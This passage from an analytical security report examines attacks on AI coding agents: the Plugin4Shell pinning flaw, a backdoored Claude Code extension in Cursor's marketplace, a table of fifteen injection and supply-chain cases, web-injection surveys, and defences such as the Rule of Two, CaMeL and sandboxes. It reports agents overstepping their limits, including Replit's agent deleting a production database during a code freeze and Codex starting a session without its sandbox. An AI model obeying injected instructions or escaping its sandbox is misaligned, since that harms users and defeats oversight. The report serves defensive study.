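Review of ordinary code isn't reliable either. In *Flawed extension scanning*, a Cursor forum user describes an extension that Cursor installed automatically while importing the user's Visual Studio Code set-up. Someone else had claimed the extension's name on OpenVSX, and the user found that the new code sent data to an outside website. The user complained that Cursor's scanning should have noticed the obfuscated code and the publisher's new GitHub account. This is one person's report, but the gap it describes is plausible, because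 the user had chosen to trust the old publisher and Cursor matched only the name.

### Plugin4Shell: a pin that agents did not check

A review covers only the version of a plugin that the reviewer saw, so plugin marketplaces deal with later changes by pinning. Git gives every saved state of a project, called a commit, a 40-character fingerprint. A marketplace can review one commit and list its fingerprint, and agents are then supposed to install only that commit, even if the author later changes the plugin.

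AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, showed that pinning did not work properly in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. The agents requested the pinned commit from Git but never checked that they had received it. As Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) explains, someone who controlled the plugin's repository could create a branch (a separate line of development) and name it after the pinned commit's fingerprint. Git then supplied the code from that branch, and the agent wrongly reported that it had installed the reviewed version. Gemini CLI had a different form of the flaw with the same result.

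The attack did not involve prompt injection. A plugin's hooks run without the model, so the attacker could take over the machine even if the model would have refused to help. According to Trent, Claude Code and Codex also update plugins automatically by default, so the attacker could replace a harmless plugin installed months earlier without the user clicking anything.

AIR built working attacks as a demonstration in May and reported the flaw in June. Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. Copilot had no fix when AIR published. *Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026) reported that Gemini CLI would not get one because Google had discontinued the tool. The fix is simple in principle, since the agent only has to compare the fingerprint of the code it received with the one the marketplace listed.

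AIR wrote that the flaw left millions of agents vulnerable, a figure that seems to count everyone who ran one of the four products. An attacker had to control a plugin that the victim had already installed, either by being its author or by stealing the author's account. AIR acknowledges that GitHub rejects branch names that look like fingerprints, so the branch trick needed a plugin hosted elsewhere. AIR does not say how many people use such plugins. Only the Gemini CLI form of the attack worked regardless of this restriction.

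The company also called Plugin4Shell the first supply chain vulnerability in the AI agent ecosystem. Malicious skills had reached users through the ClawHub marketplace seven months earlier, though the attackers abused the marketplace's openness rather than breaking one of its protections.

AIR, which sells a marketplace for agent add-ons, says its customers were not affected. It also says no marketplace can fully fix the flaw. These statements seem to conflict, but both could be true if AIR gives customers its own copies of reviewed plugins, because an agent would then never fetch code from the author's repository.

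Many users had no pinned version to rely on. A month before AIR's disclosure, Red Hat (2026) warned that a Claude Code plugin could arrive with no fixed version and no check of its contents. Reinstalling such a plugin fetched the latest code from the author's main branch. Red Hat also noted that users who agree to install a plugin are never asked about the scripts and MCP servers that its skills may call.

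AIR's earlier work suggests that an attacker could plausibly gain control of a plugin's repository. The company says that 925 skills already in use were "hijacked out from under their maintainers" through the repositories behind them, affecting 134,000 agents. Its summary doesn't make clear whether criminals did this or AIR's researchers showed that it was possible. In another project, AIR published a malicious skill and says it took control of more than 26,000 agents. AIR is the only source for these figures.

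### The backdoored Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace

On 29 October 2026, an attacker bypassed marketplace review. Cursor's *Security notice* states that its marketplace offered an altered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. At most 5,000 users received it. As with the altered Trivy extension, users had chosen a genuine product from a well-known publisher, but this time the added code contained no prompts for agents.

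Calum Hall's *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* (2026) analyses the extension for Phorion, the security company that discovered the attack. The attacker had put new code in front of the normal program, and this code ran as soon as the editor loaded the file. It sent the attacker details of the machine, including the user's name and email address and the names of environment variables, though not their values. It also added the attacker's key to the list of SSH keys the machine accepts for logins. Finally, it opened a connection to the attacker's server that let the attacker log in to the machine.

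The last part mostly failed because of mistakes in the code. On a Mac, the program first checked whether remote login was off. Without administrator rights, this check returned an error, which the program treated as a sign that remote login was already on, so it skipped the step to enable it. On Windows, it tried to run its set-up command through a program that Windows doesn't normally include.

Cursor's notice slightly understated the risk. It said the login step would fail except in the highly unusual case that someone had started Cursor with administrator rights. Hall points out that the backdoor would also work on any Mac whose owner had already turned on remote login. Uninstalling the extension did not necessarily stop the attack, because the extension's scripts kept running separately and retried the connection about once a minute.

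The first notice named only version 2.1.313. Cursor added 2.1.312 the next day in a revision that appears in the Japanese version of the notice, *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*. The file fingerprints show that the Windows file Cursor had first listed as 2.1.313 was actually 2.1.312. Someone who had 2.1.312 and checked only the version number could have concluded that they were safe, much as with the incomplete official entry for the Trivy extension. Cursor had also told users to search for the attacker's key, which would have revealed either version.

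This attack harmed real users, since the attacker controlled what Cursor distributed and collected information from their machines. Some early commentators blamed Anthropic, but *An 11-hour wait would have stopped the Claude Code extension backdoor* (Heaton, 2026) reports that an Anthropic engineer denied this. According to Heaton, Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) confirms that the altered versions never appeared on npm or in Microsoft's own marketplace.

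Cursor explained the cause in a report dated 13 November, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor* (2026). The attacker began with a stolen key from Fireworks AI, a company that Cursor used for training and running models. CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026) reports that the key opened a store of old traces, records of what Cursor's coding agents had done, mostly in 2025. Some traces still contained credentials, which the attacker used to enter more of Cursor's systems.

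Agents contributed to the breach, although nobody tricked them. When an agent reads a password while working, the password can end up in the session record, and whoever stores that record has to protect it as carefully as the password itself. Cursor said that fewer than 0.05% of users had traces exposed, which could still mean almost 500 people per million users.

According to Cursor's account in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026), the attacker used a credential from this data to place the altered files directly on the cache that served the marketplace. The files never passed through the normal upload process, so even a stricter reviewer would not have seen them. Comparing them with the files Anthropic had released would have exposed the change, but Cursor evidently had no working check of this kind when the editor installed the extension. The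 agents in Plugin4Shell also lacked one.

Heaton argues that companies should delay extension updates, because a list of approved extensions would have allowed this one. Waiting 11 hours would have avoided the altered copy, but it would also have delayed any urgent security fix. A delay protects a company only if someone else installs the bad version first and notices the problem.

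## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The altered extension in Cursor's marketplace contained no prompt, whereas the attack on Cline very probably began with one issue title. The table compares these two cases with thirteen others. It first lists cases in which agents came across the text while working, then three in which code on the victim's machine supplied the prompts (Nx, the Trivy extension and SANDWORM_MODE), and then two attacks that used only code.

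| Case | Where the hostile text sat | Who could write there | What the agent could reach | How data or code got out | Products | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | Issue title | Any GitHub user | A shell and a shared build cache | Altered package, published with a stolen token | Claude in Cline's workflow | Harm in the wild; injection inferred |
| Comment and Control | GitHub titles, comments, hidden text | Any GitHub user | API keys, GitHub tokens | Public comments, a proposed change | Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Copilot | Demonstration |
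| GitLost | Public issue | Any GitHub user | A private repository | Public comment | GitHub Agentic Workflows | Demonstration |
| ambient-code | CLAUDE.md in a proposed change | Any GitHub user | Public comments, perhaps a credential | Nothing; Claude refused | Claude Code | Failed attempt |
| GitHub MCP | Public issue | Any GitHub user | Private repositories | Proposed change to a public repository | Claude Desktop | Demonstration |
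| Agentjacking | Sentry error report | Anyone who copied a site's public key | The developer's shell | Agent ran a test package | Claude Code, Cursor, Codex | Demonstration, at real organisations |
| Ghostjacking | Firewall log | Anyone who could send a web request | Cloudflare settings | Agent changed DNS records | Cursor, Claude Code | Demonstration |
| Alibaba Cloud | The service's replies | The provider | Details of user, project and agent | No known disclosure | Agents using its command-line tool | Company confirmed it; no known harm |
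| AGENTS.md in Downloads | Instruction file | Unknown | The customer's shell | Nothing; monitoring blocked the package | Codex | Failed attempt; one source |
| ClawHavoc | Skill instructions | Almost any GitHub user | The user's machine | Password stealer, run by agent or user | OpenClaw | Real attack; victims uncounted |
| Nx | Prompt in an installation script | Holder of a stolen npm token | The user's files | Public repository in the victim's account | Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Amazon Q | Harm in the wild |
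| Trivy extension | Prompt in the extension's code | Holder of stolen credentials | Files and stored logins | No upload found | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Copilot CLI, Kiro CLI | Harm to Aqua; no confirmed theft from users |
| SANDWORM_MODE | Tool descriptions | The worm | SSH keys, cloud credentials, npm tokens | Saved to a local file | Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Cursor, Continue, Windsurf | Real attack; no named victim |
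| Plugin4Shell | No prompt | Whoever controlled the plugin | The user's machine | Plugin ran the attacker's code | Claude Code, Codex, Copilot, Gemini CLI | Demonstration |
| Cursor's marketplace | No prompt | Holder of stolen credentials | The user's machine | Connection to the attacker's server | Claude Code extension | Harm in the wild |

### What recurs

Nearly anyone could write the hostile text in seven of the fifteen cases: Cline, Comment and Control, GitLost, ambient-code, the GitHub MCP demonstration, Agentjacking and Ghostjacking. The agent then acted on the text with permissions that the writer lacked. A few of these attacks needed an insider's unwitting help, since Copilot and the GitLost workflow started only after someone assigned an issue. The pattern does not fit Alibaba Cloud, because the customer had chosen the company and logged in to its services. It only partly fits ClawHavoc,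 where almost anyone could publish a skill but the user had to install it.

The research literature and the reported cases give different impressions of where hostile text usually sits. Truong-Le and colleagues recorded where each of their 284 attacks entered and what triggered it. The most frequent pair they list, with 33 attacks, is text in a tool description that takes effect when the agent selects or calls the tool. SANDWORM_MODE is the only case in the table that used this method, and nobody has shown that it worked there.

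Shared formats helped the SANDWORM_MODE attacker most, since one MCP server could serve five assistants. The Nx and Trivy attackers sent one English prompt to several agents, but had to start each agent with its own command and settings. Attackers can also use formats much older than agents. *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports eight flaws that let a project's Git settings run commands through seven coding agents. Still, an attack often needs different text for different products. Guan and his colleagues used a different text for each of the three products in Comment and Control, and Forever Security tested Claude Code with a different file from the one that worked on Codex.

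In four cases (Cline, Nx, the Trivy extension and Cursor's marketplace), an attacker took over a software distribution channel. Each time, one compromise led to the next. Trivy's build workflow exposed a token, the token gave access to the extension, and the extension prompted agents from five other companies. Sentry's agent Seer passed an attack to Cursor without a stolen credential, by repeating a fake fix as its own advice. Most demonstrations look simpler, partly because the researchers stopped at the first leak. A real attacker could have used the keys leaked in Comment and Control to go further.

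In all four of those takeovers, the attackers used credentials to get into the release channel. They got the Nx and Trivy credentials through mistakes in build workflows that had nothing to do with language models, and the Cursor credentials from old records. Cline is the only case in which an injected instruction probably led to the credential, and the attacker there also needed a shared cache and a botched token rotation. Old weaknesses therefore account for most of the confirmed harm, but they don't explain the demonstrations through GitHub's MCP server and Cloudflare, in which the agent used only permissions its user had given it.

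Public vulnerability records also contain mostly well-known types of weakness. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) identified 24 vulnerabilities in MCP software that had received a CVE by February 2026. In 18 of them, the software failed to check input properly before using it in a command, a file path or something similar. An attacker can exploit many of the server flaws without using a model.

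CVE records are likely to favour this result because they list faults in particular products. The GitHub MCP demonstration would be hard to record this way, since every component worked as designed. The two kinds of weakness can also combine. For example, a flaw in Anthropic's Git server, described by He and colleagues and fixed in December 2025, let dangerous arguments through to the command line. An attacker could have supplied those arguments by injecting instructions into something the model read.

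### Persuading a model or doing without one

An injected instruction fails if the model refuses it, as Claude did twice at ambient-code. Plugin4Shell and the start-up hooks in later worms did not depend on the model's response. Press accounts often treat these two kinds of attack as one problem. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, argued that four attacks published within about ten days in July shared one flaw. But the article's first example did not require persuading the model. A browser extension could take over Anthropic's Claude for Chrome by faking a mouse click, because Claude's extension never checked whether a click was real.

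"Confused deputy" is a better name for what that attack shares with prompt injection, since in both a program uses its authority without establishing who is asking. The name doesn't fit every case in the table, though. In Plugin4Shell, the agents had identified who asked for the plugin but failed to check which code they had received.

An agent's refusal also matters less when the attacker's code is already running. The attackers behind Nx and SANDWORM_MODE could still profit if every agent refused. Nobody has measured how much the victims' agents added to the theft in either attack.

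### How much harm began with an injection

Cline is the only case in the table where confirmed harm probably began with an injected instruction. ClawHavoc may have caused more harm, but nobody knows how often an agent, rather than its user, ran the password stealer.

A much larger collection has the same imbalance. For *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) gathered public reports of agent incidents from January 2025 to October 2026. They kept 199 that they could verify and in which an action the agent chose had caused the harm. Of these, 89 were researchers' demonstrations on shipped products, and 76 of the 89 were prompt injections. Another 72 caused harm in the wild, and only 2 of those were prompt injections. Sixty-two of the 72 involved no attacker, as when Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database during a code freeze.

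Language models assigned these causes. One of the researchers checked 30 incidents and agreed every time, but when a model relabelled the 72 harmful incidents, it chose the same cause for only 55. The count of 2 could therefore be off by several, though probably not by enough to change the overall conclusion. The selection should also exclude attacks through start-up hooks, because no agent chooses to run a hook.

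Wang and colleagues then rebuilt 96 of the incidents offline, ran five models on them, and compared each incident with a control that lacked only the supposed cause. Incidents caused by instructions from an untrusted source ended in harm in 0 to 28% of runs, depending on the model. Incidents caused by a tool or package that was malicious or had changed after approval ended in harm in 49 to 73%. The comparison is rough, because there were 43 replications of the first type and only 13 of the second, but it suggests that an attacker gains more by getting a component installed than by leaving text for an agent to find.

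### Injections found on the web

Many people are placing instructions for AI systems on websites, but few seem to be trying to steal anything. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from a public web archive of October 2025. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. With two further searches of internet servers, they collected about 15,400 injections.

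More than half of these injected prompts were meant to make the model produce nonsense or otherwise disrupt its work. Thousands came from people who wanted to stop AI companies from reusing their text, or to expose a bot that was filling in a form. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or a system's hidden instructions. Khodayari and colleagues also tested 13 models on summarizing web pages. The models followed the injected prompts at most 8% of the time when they received plain text, and about 1% or less when the page kept its structure.

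Google scanned the same archive and found mostly pranks, attempts to promote businesses and requests that AI systems stay away. The few attempts at data theft were crude. Malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the counts, so the absolute increase may be small.

Both searches started from familiar phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint looked for similar phrases. But the text in the successful demonstrations looked like error advice, a customer request or a security finding. A search for familiar phrases would miss much of this text, so the scans probably undercount the injections most likely to work.

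Abbi Labs' *Breakdown* reports that Unit 42 found an example of the quieter kind in December 2026, when 531 web domains were serving an identical file for coding agents, written as a skill for backing up a project. An agent that followed it would copy the project's entire recorded history to an outside server. Nothing in the file is hidden, and it includes sensible precautions, such as never storing secrets with the code. Nearly all the sites with a recorded IP address were in two neighbouring ranges at one hosting company, which suggests a single operator. Unit 42 doesn't know whether any agent has followed the instructions.

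Criminals are showing interest too. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes tools sold on criminal forums, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month, that put hidden instructions into emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages. The advertisements show that sellers expect customers, but not that the tools work. Although Proofpoint sells protection against such attacks, it acknowledges that most criminals haven't changed their methods, and it suspects this is because deceiving people still works so well.

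Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* says that attackers are using web injections. Its main example is a scam page with hidden text meant to make an AI reviewer approve the page's advertisement. Unit 42, whose parent company sells protection against such attacks, knows of no confirmed case in which this worked on a deployed reviewer.

### Rare, missed or unreported

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) also notes that the academic literature is large but documented incidents are few. Successful injections may simply be rare. An attacker who can trick an employee or use a stolen password has little reason to gamble on how a model will respond.

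Poor detection must explain some of the difference. People notice a deleted database at once, which helps explain why accidents dominate the collection by Wang and colleagues. A stolen token can go unnoticed until someone uses it, and by then the text that exposed it may be gone. At Cline, the original issue title survived only in a public archive. A company attacked through a private error log would have no such archive, and its investigators might record the breach as ordinary credential theft.

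Reporting is also incomplete. Cline's post-mortem did not confirm the injection, and the three vendors in Comment and Control had issued no advisories by April.

But concealment is unlikely to explain the whole gap. People who steal credentials with ordinary code also try to hide, yet researchers regularly find their malware. If attackers were using injections to break into many companies, more of those attacks should have surfaced. Successful injections are therefore probably uncommon so far, though there have been more than the two in the collection. The evidence doesn't allow a useful estimate of how many have gone unseen.

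### Whose problem is it?

Those who see a flaw in the models can point to Agentjacking, Ghostjacking and the GitHub MCP demonstration. In all three, the connected services delivered the data they were supposed to, and the agents treated a stranger's request as part of the task. On this view, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have to fix the problem. Sentry in effect took this position when it declined to address the cause of Agentjacking.

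Results vary widely between models. In the replications by Wang and colleagues, injected instructions never caused harm with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but did in 28% of runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Training may explain part of that difference, and Claude's refusals at ambient-code suggest that a model can learn to resist. However, the replications were based on attacks that researchers had already published, and an attacker who keeps rewording a request may succeed more often. Runs with the same Claude model also led to harm 62% of the time when the source was an untrusted component. A better model would not have helped with the stolen credentials at Cursor.

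Others blame careless configuration. Cline gave a shell to an agent that only had to sort bug reports, ambient-code let any GitHub user start its reviewer, and Noma's GitLost workflow held a token that could read private files. On this view, project maintainers and users are responsible for the fixes. GitHub's documentation assigns them much of this work, and Forever Security places similar responsibility on people who start agents in the Downloads folder.

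This is a fair criticism of those set-ups, but the vendors are also partly responsible. Anthropic had published an example workflow with the same wildcard that Cline used, and Meged broke into the vendors' own projects, which ran default configurations. According to the security blog JankeSec, most coding agents have all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta" because that combination makes them useful. If so, users can't remove the risk through configuration without losing some of the functionality they installed the agent for.

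The third explanation is that these are ordinary attacks on software supply chains, with agents as a new component. It fits Nx, the Trivy extension, Plugin4Shell, Cursor's marketplace and much of SANDWORM_MODE, which spread through misspelt package names. On this view, registries, marketplaces and the people who hold publishing credentials need to act. Trent would similarly treat the agent itself as untrusted code that an adversary can steer. The supply-chain explanation accounts for most of the confirmed harm, including the later stages of the Cline attack. It explains little about the GitHub MCP demonstration, where nobody installed a hostile component or stole a token.

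The dispute over responsibility persists partly because each explanation implies that a different party should fix the problem, and companies tend to favour one that doesn't require changes to their own product. Sternberg reasonably argues that neither Sentry nor Anthropic can see the whole attack, but each could still change the part it controls.

Alibaba Cloud's case is simpler, because the company wrote the instructions itself and can stop sending them.

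## Which defences would have stopped these attacks

No single defence would have stopped all fifteen cases in the comparison. A model that never followed instructions from untrusted sources would have protected the developers in Tenet's Sentry tests. It would not have protected the people who installed the altered extension from Cursor's marketplace, because the attacker's code ran without involving a model. Most of the confirmed harm came through release credentials, so some of the most useful defences have little to do with AI.

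### Models that resist injected instructions

Vendors attack their own models and train them to continue with the user's task when they meet a hostile instruction. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker trained through self-play, which OpenAI built because its existing ways of finding weaknesses did not scale. OpenAI also said that its latest models score so well on the common robustness tests that the tests no longer distinguish between them.

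The most detailed recent figures are in the September 2026 system card (a vendor's report on a model's tests) for Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic had the security company Gray Swan run 1,804 attacks, which people had written for public competitions, across 37 scenarios. A single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time against Fable 5.1, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. With 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and 24 to 53% of the time against most others. Anthropic left out models that the competition entrants had targeted, since attacks written for a particular model work better on it. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that nobody wrote these attacks for Fable 5.1.

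A harder test used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which improves its attacks by learning from earlier results. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against Fable 5.1. It succeeded in 9.26% of attempts. A newer version of Shade, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 56.87% against the same model in the same scenarios. A low score may therefore only mean that the attacker was weak.

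| Model and test | Success per attempt | Success with repeated attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, competition attacks | 0.1% | 1.0% within 15 | Anthropic |
| Opus 5, competition attacks | 0.4% | 4.8% within 15 | Anthropic |
| Fable 5.1, Shade on coding tasks | 9.26% | 31 of 40 scenarios within 200 | Anthropic |
| Fable 5.1, newer Shade | 56.87% | 38 of 40 scenarios within 200 | Anthropic |
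| Fable 5.1, newer Shade, with injection probes | 12.80% | 36 of 40 scenarios within 200 | Anthropic |

The probes in the last row are an extra safeguard that inspects tool results before the model acts on them. They cut the success rate by more than three quarters, but a patient attacker still got through in nearly every scenario.

Another safeguard made the results worse. When a filter for dangerous cybersecurity requests stops Fable 5.1 from answering, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The newer Shade succeeded only when Opus 4.8 answered, and it failed on all 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Anthropic says it is working on how these filters interact.

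How well a model resists prompt injection also depends on the kind of task. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

Other vendors' figures are harder to compare. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October result for that model. PromptArmor, which sells AI security, reports that attacks in its *FrontierBreach* benchmark succeeded against frontier models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. It says no other known benchmark has achieved this.

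An attack that rarely succeeds on a single attempt can become likely to succeed if the attacker keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If GPT-6 Sol's score means that 2.87% of attempts succeed, the same calculation gives an attacker a better than even chance of at least one success in 24 attempts.

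Real attempts are not independent, though. Some situations are much easier to exploit than others, and repeating an attack that can't work achieves nothing. If the first Shade's attempts had been independent, a scenario would have had less than one chance in 100 million of resisting all 200, but nine of the 40 did. An attacker can also learn from a refusal and write a better attack, as the one at ambient-code tried to do. And a text that works on one copy of a model will probably work on many others, so someone who sends it to a thousand projects may succeed at hundreds or at none.

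Anthropic considers these adaptive tests unusually generous to the attacker, because real attackers usually don't know how the target is set up, and they risk detection with each attempt. This is a good argument for an agent that reads one person's email, but a weaker one for a workflow agent on a public project, where anyone can read the settings, copy the project and practise in private. Khan tested Cline's workflow that way, and the person Microsoft observed was apparently using a fork to do the same. After enough practice, an attacker may need only one attempt on the real project.

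A model more resistant to prompt injection would have helped most with Agentjacking, Ghostjacking and the GitHub MCP demonstration, which depended entirely on the model following the injected instructions. It would have made no difference to Plugin4Shell or the start-up hooks in Miasma and ChainDrop.

It might not have helped against the Trivy extension or the Nx malware either, because there the model had to refuse its apparent user, which is a different skill from ignoring a third party's instructions. The nearest test in Anthropic's September system card consists of 61 malicious requests, such as help with writing malware. Without extra safeguards, Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, refused 90.3% of the time, and Opus 5 refused 83.6%. The two skills don't always improve together. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, that model matched or beat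 Opus 5 on every injection test but refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared.

### The Rule of Two

Meta published its Agents Rule of Two in October 2025, adapting a rule that Chrome's engineers use to limit the danger of risky code. The designer of an agent assumes that injection will sometimes work and limits what the agent can do when it does. In one session, an agent may have at most two of these powers:

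- reading text from untrusted sources
- reaching private data or sensitive systems
- changing something or communicating with the outside world

If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to supervise the agent. The rule is broader than Willison's "lethal trifecta", which concerns data theft, because it also covers an agent that deletes files or changes settings. Microsoft's stricter version for workflow agents makes no exception for supervision.

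The rule would have prevented the GitLost leak, because taking away any one of the three powers would have kept the file private. The agents in the GitHub MCP demonstration and Comment and Control also had all three powers. The protection does not depend on how the attacker words the request or which model reads it.

But an agent with only two powers can still do harm, as Willison pointed out soon after Meta published the rule. The agent on the documentation fork may have had no secrets to leak, but it still prepared a change that could have stolen visitors' logins.

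A maintainer can also overlook one of an agent's powers. Cline's triage agent shared a cache with the release workflow, though it might have seemed to have access to nothing sensitive except its own API key. Splitting a task into separate sessions can leave a similar hidden connection, such as the shared AGENTS.md in Meged's attack on Codex.

How much these restrictions limit an agent's usefulness depends on its job. A triage agent can do almost all of its work without running commands or reading private repositories. Ines could have one agent answer bug reports without access to her private files, and start another herself when she needs those files. The same restrictions would limit a programmer's own agent much more, because fixing software often means reading documentation from the web, using private code and running commands within a few minutes. Having a person supervise every such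 session would remove much of the reason for using an agent.

### Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, lets an agent read untrusted text without letting that text control what the agent does next. It divides the work between two models. One receives the user's request but none of the untrusted text, and writes a short program to carry out the request. The other reads the untrusted text and extracts the values the program needs, such as a date or an address, but can't call tools.

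An ordinary interpreter then runs the program and records where each value came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, it checks those records against a security policy. If a user asks for a summary of open issues, the program fetches them, has the second model summarise them and shows the result. An attacker can't add a step that fetches the contents of a private repository by writing the request in an issue, because the model that writes the program never reads the issues.

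CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office work such as email, banking and travel booking, while guaranteeing that its policies held. An undefended agent solved 84%. The guarantee covers actions but not the truth of what the user reads, so a hostile issue could still make the second model write a misleading summary.

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft took a related approach with FIDES, which labels every piece of data by how trusted and how confidential it is. The planning model can pass an untrusted value to a tool without reading it. If the model reads the value, the system treats the rest of its work as untrusted and blocks actions that the policy reserves for trusted input.

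Either design could have prevented the leaks in GitLost and the GitHub MCP demonstration with a policy that private data must never go into a public comment. Agentjacking is harder to prevent. Someone who asks an agent to fix an unresolved error can't specify the steps in advance, because they depend on the error report's contents. A strict policy would stop the agent from running a command from the report, but the agent would also have to ask before following good advice in it. Coding agents choose many of their steps based on what they read, so these defences would probably hinder programmers more than CaMeL's result on office tasks suggests.

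In a newer way of using MCP servers, which looks similar but has a different purpose, the model writes a program that calls several tools instead of calling them one at a time. The program processes their results in a separate environment, and only the final output returns to the model. Felendler and colleagues found that this saves time and tokens. It may also reduce exposure to tool poisoning, because the agent loads only the tool descriptions that seem relevant to the request.

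But the program doesn't track which values came from strangers, and it can turn hostile text into part of the code that runs. When a program fails, these systems commonly give the model the error message word for word so it can write a new version. An attacker who controls the message can influence that version, much as the error in Hall and Engelbrecht's demonstration led Claude to a harmful command. Felendler and colleagues identified 16 classes of attack and proposed isolating the program in a container, checking the code before it runs and checking the output afterwards. CaMeL-style tracking would have to be added, because isolating the code doesn't track where its values came from.

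### Sandboxes, tool lists and approval

A sandbox restricts commands regardless of why the model issues them. A sandbox without network access would have stopped Cline's agent from downloading the attacker's package. In Forever Security's tests, the Codex sandbox blocked the installation of function-color until Codex started a second session without the sandbox. Vendors therefore have to prevent an agent from switching off its own sandbox. They also have to apply the sandbox to every tool, as Microsoft's test of Claude Code's file-reading tool showed.

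A short tool list gives an attacker fewer options. At ambient-code, Claude could not have pushed a commit even if it had obeyed the injected instructions. But the list has to include whatever the agent needs for its job, and an agent that answers the public needs a way to publish text. Google's triage agent had only four commands, and Aikido used one of them to leak credentials.

Maintainers can limit the damage from such a leak. Microsoft recommends a separate key for each workflow and environment, with only the permissions that workflow needs, and alerts when someone uses a key from a new address or in an unusual way. These measures would not have stopped the agents in Comment and Control from posting their keys, but a thief could have done less with them.

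Human approval works only if the person has the time and knowledge to judge each request. In Pengyin Shan's audit of coding assistants, half of the trials required approval. In those trials, a script granted 4,498 requests across 951 sessions, or nearly five per session, even though the task was only to install one piece of software. A programmer who sees this many harmless requests will probably start approving them without reading, which is known as approval fatigue. Even an attentive user might have approved every step of the GitHub MCP demonstration.

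Vendors have responded by asking users for permission less often. Anthropic said in October 2025 that sandboxing had cut permission requests by 84% in its own use of Claude Code. Auto mode, now Claude Code's default, goes further by using a classifier to block potentially dangerous tool calls, while the probes inspect incoming text. Anthropic points out that an attack has to get past both. Its published figures for Shade show what the probes add, but not how often the classifier would have stopped the attacks the probes missed.

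Approval is more useful for rare and serious actions. In Ghostjacking, a user who had asked for a review of a firewall log might well have noticed a request to change the company's DNS records if it had been the only approval request that day. No approval step would have helped against the Nx malware, because it started its agents with confirmations turned off.

### Short-lived credentials, signatures and pins

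Trusted publishing lets a project publish packages without storing a token. When the project's build workflow runs, the registry verifies the project and workflow, then issues a short-lived credential. The Nx attacker stole a stored npm token, so trusted publishing would have left no such token to steal. It doesn't help if the attacker's code is running inside the release workflow, because that code can request a credential as the genuine release steps can.

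Pipeline Mag's *AI Coding Assistants Skip the Labels Before They Install* (2026), which the site labels as AI-generated, cites the Cloud Security Alliance on an attack of this kind in May. The attackers stole credentials from the memory of build machines and published malicious versions of 172 packages. Those versions had valid provenance, a signed record of where and how a package was built. The records correctly identified the build system but could not show that an attacker had taken it over.

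Trusted publishing also had a flaw. Adebayo (2026), in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*, reports that npm identified a trusted project by its GitHub name, not its permanent ID number. If a project gave up its name, someone else could presumably claim it and publish as the original. The security company Bloom found more than 1,500 exposed packages and estimated that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and up to 350 on a programmer's machine. These figures come only from Bloom, which has an interest in the problem looking large.

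Provenance records protect users only if someone checks them before installing. The unauthorised Cline release lacked the signed record that earlier versions had, so anyone who checked could have noticed. Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, tested whether coding assistants check for such records. Shan preregistered the hypothesis and analysis before the first trial and used six real research projects. Some copies of each project had a signature, a build record, a list of components or a statement of official channels. Others had none of these, or had material signed by the wrong party.

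The assistants opened any of this information before installing in only nine of 1,920 trials (0.5%) across three models. They never ran a command to verify it, so they could not have detected a wrong signature. All nine cases involved Claude Sonnet 5. Three occurred in the half of the trials with an approval step and six in the half without, so being asked for approval did not make the assistants more careful. In a smaller supplement, the more capable Claude Fable 5 opened none of it in 50 trials.

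The assistants had to install a copy of the software that was already on the machine, in a container without internet access. They might have been more careful with an unfamiliar package from a public registry. The study therefore measures what assistants do by default in one setting, not whether they can check a signature when asked. Shan's recommendation that the program around the model should do the checking is still sound, because that program can run the same check every time with little overhead.

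Pinning a version protects users from later changes. Someone whose settings specified Cline's previous version would not have received 2.3.0, and the users of a pinned plugin should not receive code that nobody reviewed. But the program has to check that it received the pinned version, which the four agents in Plugin4Shell failed to do. Pinning also delays security fixes, and it gives no protection if the pinned version was malicious from the start, as with the skills on ClawHub.

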